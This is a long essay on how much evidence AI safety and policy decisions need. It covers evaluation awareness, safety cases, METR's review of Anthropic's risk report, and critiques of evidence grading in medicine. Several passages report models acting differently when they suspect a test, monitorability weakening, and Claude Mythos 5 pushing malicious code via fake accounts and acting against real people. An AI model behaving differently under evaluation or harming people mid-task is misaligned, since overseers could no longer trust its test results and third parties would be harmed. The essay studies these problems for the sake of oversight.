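Even a test that perfectly samples real tasks can mislead if the model can tell it from real use and acts differently. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

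The 96% figure does not show that wondering about tests changed how Mythos 5.2 behaved. If the model wonders about tests just as often in real use, it can't tell tests from real use, and its test results may carry over well. The danger is greatest when a model suspects most tests, rarely suspects anything in real use, and behaves better when it is suspicious.

In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If such a model passes 3,000 tests but suspects 96% of them, only the other 120 are informative about real use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 3/120, or 2.5%, which would allow 2.5 million failures in 100 million uses. Actual models are probably not this extreme, but the size of the correction is unknown until someone measures it.

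Anthropic used an automated judge to score whether, in transcripts from its automated safety audits, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The judge found such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

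A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or it may behave worse because it concludes, as Mythos 5 often did in AISI's exercise, that no real person can get hurt. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the test.

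Randomised experiments could help settle such disputes. Researchers would give a model the same tasks many times, randomly adding or removing details that make a task look artificial, and compare the failure rates. If the rates were almost the same and the confidence interval for the difference was narrow, that would be good evidence that test results carry over to real use, at least for the kinds of artificial detail the researchers varied.

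If tests before release prove less, developers have to rely more on monitoring during use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which one AI system reviews the actions and written reasoning of another to stop it before it causes harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor's success on last year's model is therefore only indirect evidence that it will work on this year's.

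### Safety cases

No single test can establish that a system is safe, so some developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They borrowed this practice from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out that attack". The evidence might be test results, a mathematical proof or records from real use. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim.

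The table outlines a safety case for a hypothetical coding agent. The case's main claim is that the agent will not damage systems outside its assigned task.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely strays from its task. | Thousands of test runs | The agent behaves in use as it does in tests. |
| If it strays, limits on its access stop it. | Engineers' attempts to get past the limits | Customers set up the limits in the same way as the engineers. |
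| If the limits fail, a monitor stops the agent in time. | The share of staged incidents that the monitor caught | Real incidents resemble the staged ones. |

Suppose the agent strays in 1 run in 1,000, the limits fail 1 time in 100, and the monitor misses 1 incident in 10. If these failures are independent, the agent does damage in 1 run in a million. But if whatever disables the limits always disables the monitor too, the rate is 1 in 100,000. Even with excellent evidence for each of the three rates, wrongly assuming independence could make the estimated risk ten times too low.

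Some safety cases need every supporting claim to be true, so a case with many claims can be weak even when each claim is well supported. If there are eight claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Assessors can express their confidence in a claim or decision as a Bayesian probability or as expert estimates collected under a fixed procedure. They can also use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets them leave part of their belief unassigned when they don't know. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) accepts all of these methods, as long as somebody independent can reconstruct how the evidence led to the result. It proposes that an organisation go ahead with a decision only if its confidence exceeds a threshold it set beforehand.

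Srivastava and Sah also insist that confidence is a property of the evidence, not of the system. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both measure an accuracy of 94%. Hospital A introduced the model at random, so it can compare the results with the previous standard of care, and it records when doctors override the model. Hospital B let doctors use the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend its use of the model with high confidence. However, they don't say how to calculate the confidence score, so two assessors could still give the same evidence quite different scores.

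Lee and colleagues explain why AI doesn't fit traditional safety cases. Aircraft engineers design a control system to a specification, list the ways it could fail, and show that the design deals with each one. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. They often have no agreed standard of correct behaviour to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever people use now. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, the model may also change after the company writes its safety case. Lee and colleagues therefore propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements and revising the case as the measurements change.

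### The search for confirming evidence

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed serious fire hazards. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this mistake and that engineers should look for ways the system could be dangerous.

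Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases", to remind the people who write them to look for risks. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a more thorough change. Engineers would list every reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the reasoning, and would gain confidence only by eliminating those doubts. For the coding agent, one doubt would be that it had recognised the tests. A thousand more clean tests of the same kind would do nothing to remove that doubt, so they would add no confidence. The method can't address doubts that nobody has thought of, and a count of eliminated doubts is misleading if the most serious one remains.

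Another remedy is to have a separate team try to refute the case that the system is safe, ideally a team whose income doesn't depend on the developer. The developer can also state before testing which results would make it delay the release, since the tests won't affect its decision if it can't name any such results.

GRADE reviewers are better protected against one-sided evidence because they search for every study on the question, including unfavourable ones, before rating any, while the writer of a safety case chooses what to include. But GRADE rates only studies of an effect, and the argument in a safety case may need much more than those. GRADE reviewers could rate the trial of novices in the laboratory, but they have no procedure for combining that rating with a proof about a piece of software, a test of the model's safeguards and a plan to monitor its users.

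Assessors could combine the two methods by using GRADE's five domains to rate each set of studies, then checking whether the conclusion would follow even if all the studies were right. A safety case is weak if it depends on the claim that AI gives novices little or no help in the laboratory. If it depends mainly on safeguards that keep novices from getting such help, the low rating matters less, and assessors should spend most of their time on the safeguards.

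### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an unusually detailed argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment the company already knows about.

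A third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four separate arguments support this claim, but each justifies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. They concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Together, they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are unlikely to fail at the same time. But if earlier models also recognised when they were being tested, the first and last arguments could fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

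Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent security incidents involving its models.

METR's review, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as relatively lightweight, followed in October. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence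 suggested.

How long a safety conclusion lasts depends on the reasons for it. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument may fail as soon as the developer trains a more capable one. An argument based on good alignment training or strong safeguards might still hold for the new model, though the developer would have to check. Anthropic and METR both called the risk low, but METR's reasoning is much less reassuring about the next model.

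METR's doubt about detection is also a reason to trust the rating less. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and the company's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if that were true. If they would also produce that rating 70% of the time when the risk was higher, the reader should end up only 84% sure (0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.84). If they would produce it only 10% of the time when the risk was higher, the reader should end up 97% sure. This is why a developer should test its methods on models with known faults before relying on the results.

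METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted the alignment assessment, and noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

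A record of public use avoids some of the problems with tests, because the users and tasks are real. But it covers only harms that somebody noticed and reported, and it doesn't cover what models do with the access they have inside Anthropic. It also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies should publish their evidence. The examples Anthropic withheld from its public report support her argument, because without them the public had reason to think better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore thinks discussions of outside audits should have started with producing new evidence rather than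 verifying what companies already claim.

She gives three reasons for making that evidence public. Companies would learn more from one another, which is hard now because legal and social barriers impede private exchanges between competitors, and public reports rarely contain enough detail to copy a safety method. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast development, could help set standards. People could also judge the evaluators, which is difficult when only a verdict is published because a careless or overly friendly review then looks the same as a good one.

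The dispute over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 supports her view. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the incident, so other researchers can compare the two and design an experiment to settle the question. They can do much less with METR's November assessment of Anthropic because the company redacted most of the key evidence.

Anthropic's reason for those redactions was that the details could speed up its competitors. That is a real drawback of publication and might itself increase risk. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some commercial information, and says that METR withheld its own prompts and code from a report on another incident. Her argument is strongest for material that would barely help a competitor build a better model, such as how many staged incidents a monitor missed, or how often a model behaved differently when it suspected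 a test.

Publishing the tests themselves can also make them easier for later models to recognise, because the tests may end up in those models' training data. Evaluators can reduce this problem as examination boards do, by publishing the results, the marking scheme and some sample questions, and keeping the other questions for the next round.

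## Objections to ranking evidence by study design

GRADE reviewers start randomised trials at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low, before examining any of them closely. Philosophers, statisticians and education researchers have criticised this practice for more than twenty years. Borgerson, a philosopher, complained that advocates of evidence-based medicine had said little about why they rank methods at all, and reconstructed two reasons from their writings: the top-ranked methods are supposed to isolate causes and minimise bias. If the critics are right, reviewers may be underrating most of the evidence about AI, because so little of it comes from randomised trials.

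### Balance in a single trial

*What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (Worrall, 2002) points out that randomisation can't guarantee that two groups are alike in every respect, including respects nobody has thought of, although people often say it does. Any one factor, such as help at home, will probably be spread fairly evenly between the groups. But indefinitely many factors could affect the result, so the chance that at least one is badly uneven may be high. With 100 independent factors, each with a 5% chance of a serious imbalance, that chance is more than 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

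Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, write the result of a trial as a sum:

difference between the groups' averages = average effect of the treatment + net imbalance in everything else

Randomisation makes the effect of other differences between the groups zero on average over endless imaginary repetitions of a trial, but it doesn't limit the size of that effect in the one trial that researchers actually ran. Deaton and Cartwright quote a manual from two development banks that wrongly describes a trial as having "eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might explain the difference in outcomes.

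Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, replies that the groups never needed to be balanced. He gives the example of rolling a red die and a black die, which have a 1 in 12 chance of totalling 10. If the red die has landed but nobody has seen it, the chance is still 1 in 12, though anyone who looked would revise it to either zero or 1 in 6. Hidden imbalances are like the unseen die. A confidence interval already allows for them, and the usual calculation would be wrong if the groups were perfectly matched. When researchers notice an imbalance, they can adjust for it, as Becker and colleagues did when harder tasks were assigned by chance to the AI group.

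The number of factors doesn't matter either. In the hypothetical tutor trial with 100 pupils in each group, marks had a standard deviation of 20 and the standard error was 2.8. Suppose that 100 independent, equally important factors produce all of that spread. Each factor alone would give marks a standard deviation of 2 (because √100 × 2 = 20), and a typical chance imbalance in it would shift the result by about 0.28 marks. Together, the factors would typically shift it by √100 × 0.28, or 2.8 marks. With 10,000 factors, each would have a tenth of the effect, and the total would still be 2.8 marks.

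Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, defends randomisation on the grounds that it makes a large imbalance in the total influence of other factors unlikely and lets researchers calculate how unlikely. Deaton and Cartwright accept that only the net effect matters and that imbalance doesn't invalidate the standard error. They still worry about a single powerful factor that happens to be unevenly distributed between groups, and about significance tests when a few participants gain far more than the rest. Such uneven gains are plausible for AI, judging by the 20-hour tasks that one developer kept out of METR's follow-up.

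Worrall calls one argument for randomising "cast-iron", which is that it stops the people running a trial from steering particular patients towards a treatment, but adds that other methods might also do this. This argument is most of the case for randomising studies of AI, because keen pupils sign up for AI tutors and programmers use AI for the tasks that suit it best. Larroulet Philippi concludes in *There Is Cause to Randomize* that the philosophers' arguments don't establish that there is no reason to randomise, which seems right.

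### Results from somewhere else

Even a perfectly balanced trial shows only what happened to the people in it. Deaton and Cartwright explain that the effect may differ elsewhere because a cause produces its effect only when certain other things are in place, just as a lever toasts bread only when it is part of a toaster. They call these other things support factors.

Suppose an AI tutor raises marks by 5 for pupils who have both a working device and a teacher who follows up, and has no effect on other pupils. The average gain would be 4.5 marks in a trial where 90% of pupils have both, but 1.5 marks in a district where 30% do. Neither average is the tutor's general effect, because each depends on the share of pupils who have both.

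The effects of real programmes vary as much as this. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how school attendance changes when governments pay families that meet requirements such as sending their children to school. The estimates range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, though all but four are positive. The payments depend on parents wanting the money and having a school within reach. These conditions are common, so the payments work in many countries, but they can't work where there is no school.

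People can also apply an estimate from one experiment too widely. An American experiment on health insurance estimated that medical spending falls by 0.1 to 0.2% for every 1% rise in the share that patients pay. Policy analysts have since treated that figure as if it held everywhere. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with METR's 19% slowdown, or with any other figure for how much AI speeds up work.

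This objection is sound, but it applies equally to observational studies, as Deaton and Cartwright say, so it doesn't justify ranking trials lower. It is a reason to treat "it worked there" and "it will work here" as separate claims that need separate evidence. GRADE reviewers do this when they rate down for indirectness, but a head teacher who sees the lower rating learns only to be less sure of the gain and doesn't get a better estimate for their school.

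Deaton and Cartwright would also reverse Core GRADE's default: they want a reason to believe that an effect carries over before anyone assumes it does. To help supply that reason, a school could list the support the Gemini tutor had in Sierra Leone, including a worker who kept the devices running and teachers who planned lessons around the tool, and check which of these the school could provide.

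### Evidence about mechanisms

The doctors who launched evidence-based medicine in 1992 told clinicians to rely less on reasoning from how the body works and more on clinical research. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that this went too far, because establishing a cause in the health sciences requires evidence both that the outcome varies with the supposed cause and that a mechanism connects the two. A correlation alone could also be due to chance, confounding, or the effect running in the opposite direction. Members of EBM+, a programme that grew out of this argument, want review panels to search for evidence of mechanisms, such as laboratory experiments, and to assess it as carefully as they assess trials.

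Defenders of the ranking reply that reasoning from mechanisms has a bad record. From the 1950s, Benjamin Spock's popular baby book advised parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts so that they wouldn't choke if they vomited. Researchers later linked front sleeping to sudden infant death. The heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats and increased deaths are another example. Supporters of EBM+ can answer that Spock's explanation was plausible but had little evidence behind it, and that assessing the evidence would have shown this.

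GRADE reviewers sometimes consider evidence about mechanisms. The WHO panel, for example, used laboratory tests when it judged that old antibody trials no longer applied to omicron. But EBM+ is right that none of the five domains covers the quality of mechanistic evidence, so two panels could treat the same laboratory result differently without breaking any rule.

Some AI trials already include this kind of evidence about how people use the systems. The message logs in the Tennessee trial weaken the case that the AI caused the pupils' gain, and METR's screen recordings make the measured slowdown easier to believe.

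Evidence about what happens inside a model is harder to interpret. Anthropic's readings of the internal state of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to particular choices, which is a step towards establishing a mechanism. Researchers would also have to show how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, an estimate that cheema found missing.

### Labels and single grades

Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of science, argues that ranking designs is a mistake because quality varies so much within each one. A ranking by design would put METR's randomised trial, with 246 tasks and a published analysis, level with a randomised trial of 20 pupils marked by the company that made the tutor. Stegenga also objects to condensing many considerations into a single grade. The size of a study can be weighed against its blinding or its relevance in many defensible ways, which can give the same evidence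 different grades. For example, the two rules for using ROBUST-RCT described earlier could give one unblinded trial of programmers different ratings, one at high risk of bias and the other at low risk.

Cochrane's guidance partly supports this objection. *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects* (Reeves, Deeks and colleagues, 2024) recommends that reviewers focus on specific features of a study, such as which parts the researchers planned in advance, rather than on labels like "cohort study". GRADE reviewers also consider more than the label when they rate down badly run trials, but the starting level still depends on the label.

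Organisations disagree about which study designs should start with a higher rating. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, starts both randomised and non-randomised trials at high certainty, and only observational studies at low. It also describes an American public health body, the Community Preventive Services Task Force, which counts several designs as strong evidence, including non-randomised trials, studies that follow groups forward in time, and repeated measurements before and after a change in places that made it and places that didn't.

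Randomised trials are not always the best design for the decisions public health bodies face, and many decisions about AI are similar. Suppose a state gives an AI tutor to half its school districts this year and the rest next year, and compares test results between the two halves throughout. The task force could count that as strong evidence, while Core GRADE would start it at low certainty. The rating should depend on how the state chose which districts went first. The comparison is weak if the keenest districts volunteered, but it may be nearly as good as a random draw if the state went in alphabetical order.

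The defence of GRADE's single grade is that reviewers publish their reasons beside it, but readers may not look at them. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the *BMJ*, argues that people use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed trials instead of asking whether the trials were any good. Its main example, breast cancer screening, is poor support for this complaint because, as the letter concedes, nobody formally applied GRADE there. The danger is still real, because a vendor could quote the "moderate" in the illustrative rating of AI tutors and leave out the column that shows how easily it could have been "low".

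### Effects that need no trial

In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a mock systematic review in the *BMJ*. They searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for one.

Worrall makes the same point with real treatments. Doctors adopted penicillin for pneumonia and appendix removal for appendicitis without waiting for randomised trials, and Worrall does not consider their evidence second best. The founders of evidence-based medicine had already conceded in 1996 that treatments that save people from otherwise fatal conditions do not need such trials. GRADE formalises that concession by allowing evidence to be rated up when effects are very large.

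It is hard to tell which treatments are, like parachutes, so clearly effective that they need no trial. Michael Hayes and co-authors (2018) collected medical practices that writers had compared to a parachute. Researchers had run trials of most of them, and only a minority of the tested practices had shown a clear benefit.

The history of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates newborns' blood outside the body, shows how insisting on a trial can put patients at risk. Worrall recounts that more than 80% of babies with a severe lung condition had died on conventional treatment, while a team in Michigan lost fewer than 20% of the babies it treated with ECMO. The team was already convinced that ECMO worked, but it ran a trial because it expected colleagues to dismiss a comparison with past patients. To limit the harm, it used a design in which each success made the next baby more likely to get the same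 treatment. The one baby who received conventional care died, and the eleven who received ECMO lived. Critics found a single control patient unconvincing, and Deaton and Cartwright describe a second trial in which four of ten babies died on conventional care and none of nine died on ECMO.

Under GRADE's rule for large effects, the original comparison might have reached moderate certainty without either trial. But only 40% of the control babies in the second trial died, about half the historical rate. In a larger British trial, published in 1996 and covering a wider range of conditions, 54 of 92 babies died on conventional care and 30 of 93 on ECMO. The Michigan team was right that ECMO saved lives, but the comparison with past patients probably exaggerated how many. Whether a more accurate estimate was worth the deaths in the control groups is an ethical question.

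Some effects of AI, like those of parachutes, are obvious without a controlled trial. If someone who has never programmed asks a model for a working program and has one a minute later, nobody needs a control group to conclude that the model made the difference. Most claimed benefits are more modest, and people's confidence in them is a poor guide to whether they are real. Even experts incorrectly predicted the direction of the effect in METR's 2025 trial.

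In 2018 Robert Yeh and co-authors ran a randomised trial of parachutes. They assigned 23 volunteers to jump from a parked aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack, and found no difference in deaths or serious injuries. Passengers on real flights had declined to take part. The randomisation was sound, but the trial had recruited only people who didn't need a parachute. METR had a milder form of this problem in its follow-up, when the developers who relied most on AI refused to join or withheld the tasks they wanted to use it for. GRADE reviewers would rate the parachute trial down for indirectness if they noticed that the aircraft was parked.

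### What education is for

In 2007, the education theorist Gert Biesta objected that asking "what works" assumes that everybody already agrees on what education should achieve, and that teaching is a neutral means of achieving it. He rejects both assumptions, and argues that pupils also learn from the means their teachers use. Even if research proved that beating children was the most effective way to stop them misbehaving, he argues, teachers should not do it, because it would also teach children that violence is an acceptable way to get what they want.

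An AI tutor could likewise raise pupils' marks while teaching them to ask a machine when a problem is hard. Some parents would accept that, since adults work this way too, and others would think the school had failed.

GRADE allows for part of this concern, since reviewers can list outcomes that nobody has measured and a panel can still reject an effective programme. But panels tend to work with whatever researchers have measured, and the main results of the three AI tutor trials from 2026 were all test scores or course grades. Even with a complete table of outcomes, a school would still have to judge how many marks a pupil's independence is worth. Biesta's argument leaves the question of marks answerable and important, but it shows that the answer alone can't settle whether to use the tutor.

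### How often trials and observational studies disagree

The case for starting non-randomised studies two levels below trials is partly empirical. The practice would be hard to defend if both kinds of study usually gave the same answers. Worrall thought that research published around 2000 had already shown that they do, and wrote that it had "completely blown" the argument from the better record of trials "out of the water".

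Cochrane's latest comparison found that observational studies and randomized trials give similar estimates on average. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) examined 47 reviews that compared the two kinds of study on the same health questions. In the main analysis, which covered 34 of the reviews, the ratio between the two kinds of estimate was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15), where 1 means perfect agreement. Toews and colleagues rated this finding as low certainty because many of the reviews had weaknesses and their results varied a great deal.

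Two kinds of study can agree on average and still disagree widely on individual questions. If observational studies doubled the true effect on one question and halved it on the next, the average ratio would be 1, but both answers would be badly wrong. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of study across 346 questions about drugs and also found no consistent bias in either direction. But for 35% of the questions, one kind of study gave an odds ratio at least twice as favourable as the other, and for 37.6% the two led to different conclusions about whether the drug had a statistically clear benefit.

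Much of that disagreement is due to chance, because the trials were small, with a median of 100 participants. The gap was larger than chance would readily explain for 15.6% of the questions, about three times the 5% expected if the two kinds of study really agreed. One kind of study showed a clear benefit and the other a clear harm on only 4 of the 346 questions.

One of their results seems to conflict with the Australian rule. When researchers had assigned the treatments themselves, but not at random, the results differed from those of randomised trials by more than chance would explain for 25.4% of questions. Such disagreements were less common for purely observational studies. A non-randomised study therefore doesn't seem to deserve a higher starting rank just because it is called a trial.

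Nutrition research shows the same pattern. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (2025) paired 54 trials with similar observational studies. The average ratio between their effect estimates was 1.00, but the ratio for a new pair could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.64 to 1.56. *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials* (Golder, Loke and Bland, 2011) found that the two kinds of study also give similar estimates of harms on average. This is useful for AI because researchers can rarely assign people at random to something they expect to hurt them.

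These comparisons can't show which kind of study was right. Worrall notes that when trials find smaller effects than observational studies, the trials could be understating the effects or the observational studies could be overstating them. The two kinds of study may also have included different patients.

The average agreement between randomised and non-randomised studies in medicine probably would not hold for AI. Medical researchers can adjust for age, diagnosis and past treatment, using records built up over decades. A company's usage data may include nothing about how motivated its customers are. In education, the averages differ even across all the research. Among the 645 evaluations that Cheung and Slavin examined, the average effect was 0.23 standard deviations in non-randomised studies and 0.16 in randomised ones. That difference matters for a typical AI benefit of around 0.2, which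 is also far too small to qualify for rating up. A lower starting rating is therefore reasonable for most usage studies of AI, though a fixed gap of two levels looks too harsh for a well-designed phased introduction.

### Whether the grades predict anything

Because GRADE relies on judgement, two reviewers can grade the same evidence differently. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) had pairs of researchers grade 160 bodies of evidence using a US government version of GRADE. Agreement was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. In 2013, Reem Mustafa and co-authors, some of them GRADE developers, had found agreement of about 0.7. Both figures are well above the 0.16 that Minozzi and co-authors reported for overall ratings with RoB 2, but another team would probably still differ by a level fairly often.

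A harder test is whether the grades predict which estimates will change as new studies arrive. Gartlehner and colleagues surveyed experts, who expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to stay stable and no more than a third of those in the lowest grade. In fact, 71 to 76% of high-grade estimates stayed stable, depending on the definition of stability, as did 54% of those in the lowest grade on the strictest definition. Given one estimate that later changed and one that didn't, the grades would identify the stable one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The full report concludes that many of the low grades appear too strict.

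*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) is kinder to the top grade. It compared 150 Cochrane reviews with their later updates. Of the 29 results that reviewers had rated high, 27 kept the same direction and the same statistical significance. The other three grades barely differed from one another:

| Original GRADE rating | Results that kept their direction and significance |
|---|---|
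| High | 93% |
| Moderate | 76% |
| Low | 65% |
| Very low | 75% |

The number of separate faults that reviewers had recorded was a better guide to whether a result would stay the same. Results with one fault stayed the same 75% of the time, those with two 68%, and those with three 62%. Readers might therefore learn more from the number of faults listed beside a grade than from the grade itself.

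In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues also compared 150 pairs of Cochrane analyses and reached a somewhat different conclusion. They treated an estimate as probably true if it changed very little after an update. With a 10% margin, the probability fell steadily, by about 20% for each step down in the rating. With a stricter 5% margin, the steady decline was less clear, but 53% of high-certainty estimates stayed within the margin, against 25% of the rest. The results of these studies depend heavily on how large a difference counts as a change.

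Stability is also an imperfect test of truth. An updated estimate includes the old studies as well as the new ones, so an estimate from a large body of evidence, which is more likely to earn a high rating, will change less even if the evidence is no more trustworthy. An estimate can remain stable because every new study repeats the same mistake. If each new trial of an AI tutor used a test written by the tutor's maker, the pooled gain might be stable but much too high.

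## How much evidence a decision should require

How sure somebody needs to be before acting depends on how bad a mistake in either direction would be, which a certainty rating doesn't include. A driver who smells petrol stops the car without finding out how often that smell comes before a fire. The evidence is weak, but stopping takes a few minutes and a fire could kill.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

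The GRADE Handbook lists five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation on evidence of low or very low certainty. The AI counterparts in this table are invented.

| Situation | Medical example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit in a life-threatening emergency | Give plasma or vitamin K to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull | Shut down an agent that is attacking outside networks |
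| Weak evidence of benefit, strong evidence of harm or high cost | Don't scan healthy people from head to toe for cancer | Don't replace a school's reading specialists with an untried tutor |
| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, strong evidence that one does less harm | Treat an early stomach lymphoma with antibiotics before considering radiotherapy or surgery | Choose a model without internet access if it seems to do the job as well |
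| Strong evidence that two options work equally well, weak evidence that one does more harm | Avoid ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy | Avoid the one of two equally fast coding assistants that may leak code |
| Strong evidence of a modest benefit, weak evidence of a possible catastrophe | Don't give testosterone to men who have or are at risk of prostate cancer | Don't release a model that saves biologists a little time and might help someone start an epidemic |

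The exception for catastrophic harm applies only when the benefit is modest. Few developers would call their model's benefits modest, and if the benefits are large, the panel has to weigh them against the possible catastrophe.

Panels also make strong recommendations on weak evidence when none of these exceptions applies. Paul Alexander and co-authors (2014) examined 289 strong recommendations in World Health Organization guidelines and found that 160 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. In a later paper, they judged that only about one in six of those 160 fitted any of the five exceptions. An AI regulator with a similar list would probably be tempted to do the same.

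### A threshold for precautions

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, which otherwise happens with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × H. The precaution is worth its cost when

p × H > C, which is the same as p > C / H

If H is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 0.1%. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer used the same reasoning in 1975 to work out when doctors should treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis.

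The threshold also determines how much testing is enough. By the rule of three, a model that passes 3,000 independent, realistic tests could still fail in up to 0.1% of uses. Suppose the precaution is to have a person check each use. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a check, the threshold is 2%, and 3,000 clean tests are more than enough to justify skipping the checks. If a failure costs 1,000 times as much, they are barely enough. If it costs 100,000 times as much, the developer would need 300,000 clean tests.

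Uncertainty about p does not by itself justify inaction. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a new kind of model is almost harmless, with a 0.01% chance of causing the harm, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a 1% chance of causing the harm. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%. This is just above the 0.1% threshold, so the regulator should take the precaution even though the model is probably almost harmless.

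Evidence could spare the regulator that cost. If a test could show which kind of model this is, the regulator would take the precaution only for the dangerous kind. The expected loss would fall from C to 0.9 × 0.1C + 0.1 × C = 0.19C, so the test would be worth up to 0.81C if the result came in time.

### The objection from speculative harms

Anyone who wants a precaution can justify it by imagining a bigger harm. If H is a billion times C, the threshold is one in a billion, and nobody can say whether an unprecedented event is more or less likely than that. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of risks from artificial general intelligence aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, applying the formula to these risks means basing policy on a made-up number.

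One reply is that precautions can cause catastrophes too. A rule that delays careful developers might let a careless one build a dangerous system first. If the precaution itself adds a probability q of the same harm, the condition becomes

p − q > C / H

A larger H no longer settles the matter, because it doesn't show whether p is bigger than q. Someone who proposes a precaution therefore needs some evidence that it would prevent more harm than it causes, though that evidence can be weak by GRADE's standards. Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, which is a good reason to think that containing such agents reduces harm. A story is a much weaker reason if nobody has observed any of its steps.

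Precautions also compete for money and attention. A regulator that can adopt only ten of a hundred proposed precautions must rank them, and speculative ones will usually rank low unless they require very little of either.

These replies work well when H is a thousand times C, since evidence can often show whether a probability is nearer to 1% or 0.01%. When H is a billion times C, the objection still largely holds. A decision-maker can then reasonably prefer precautions that take few resources and are easy to reverse, but cannot show by calculation that they are worthwhile.

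### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

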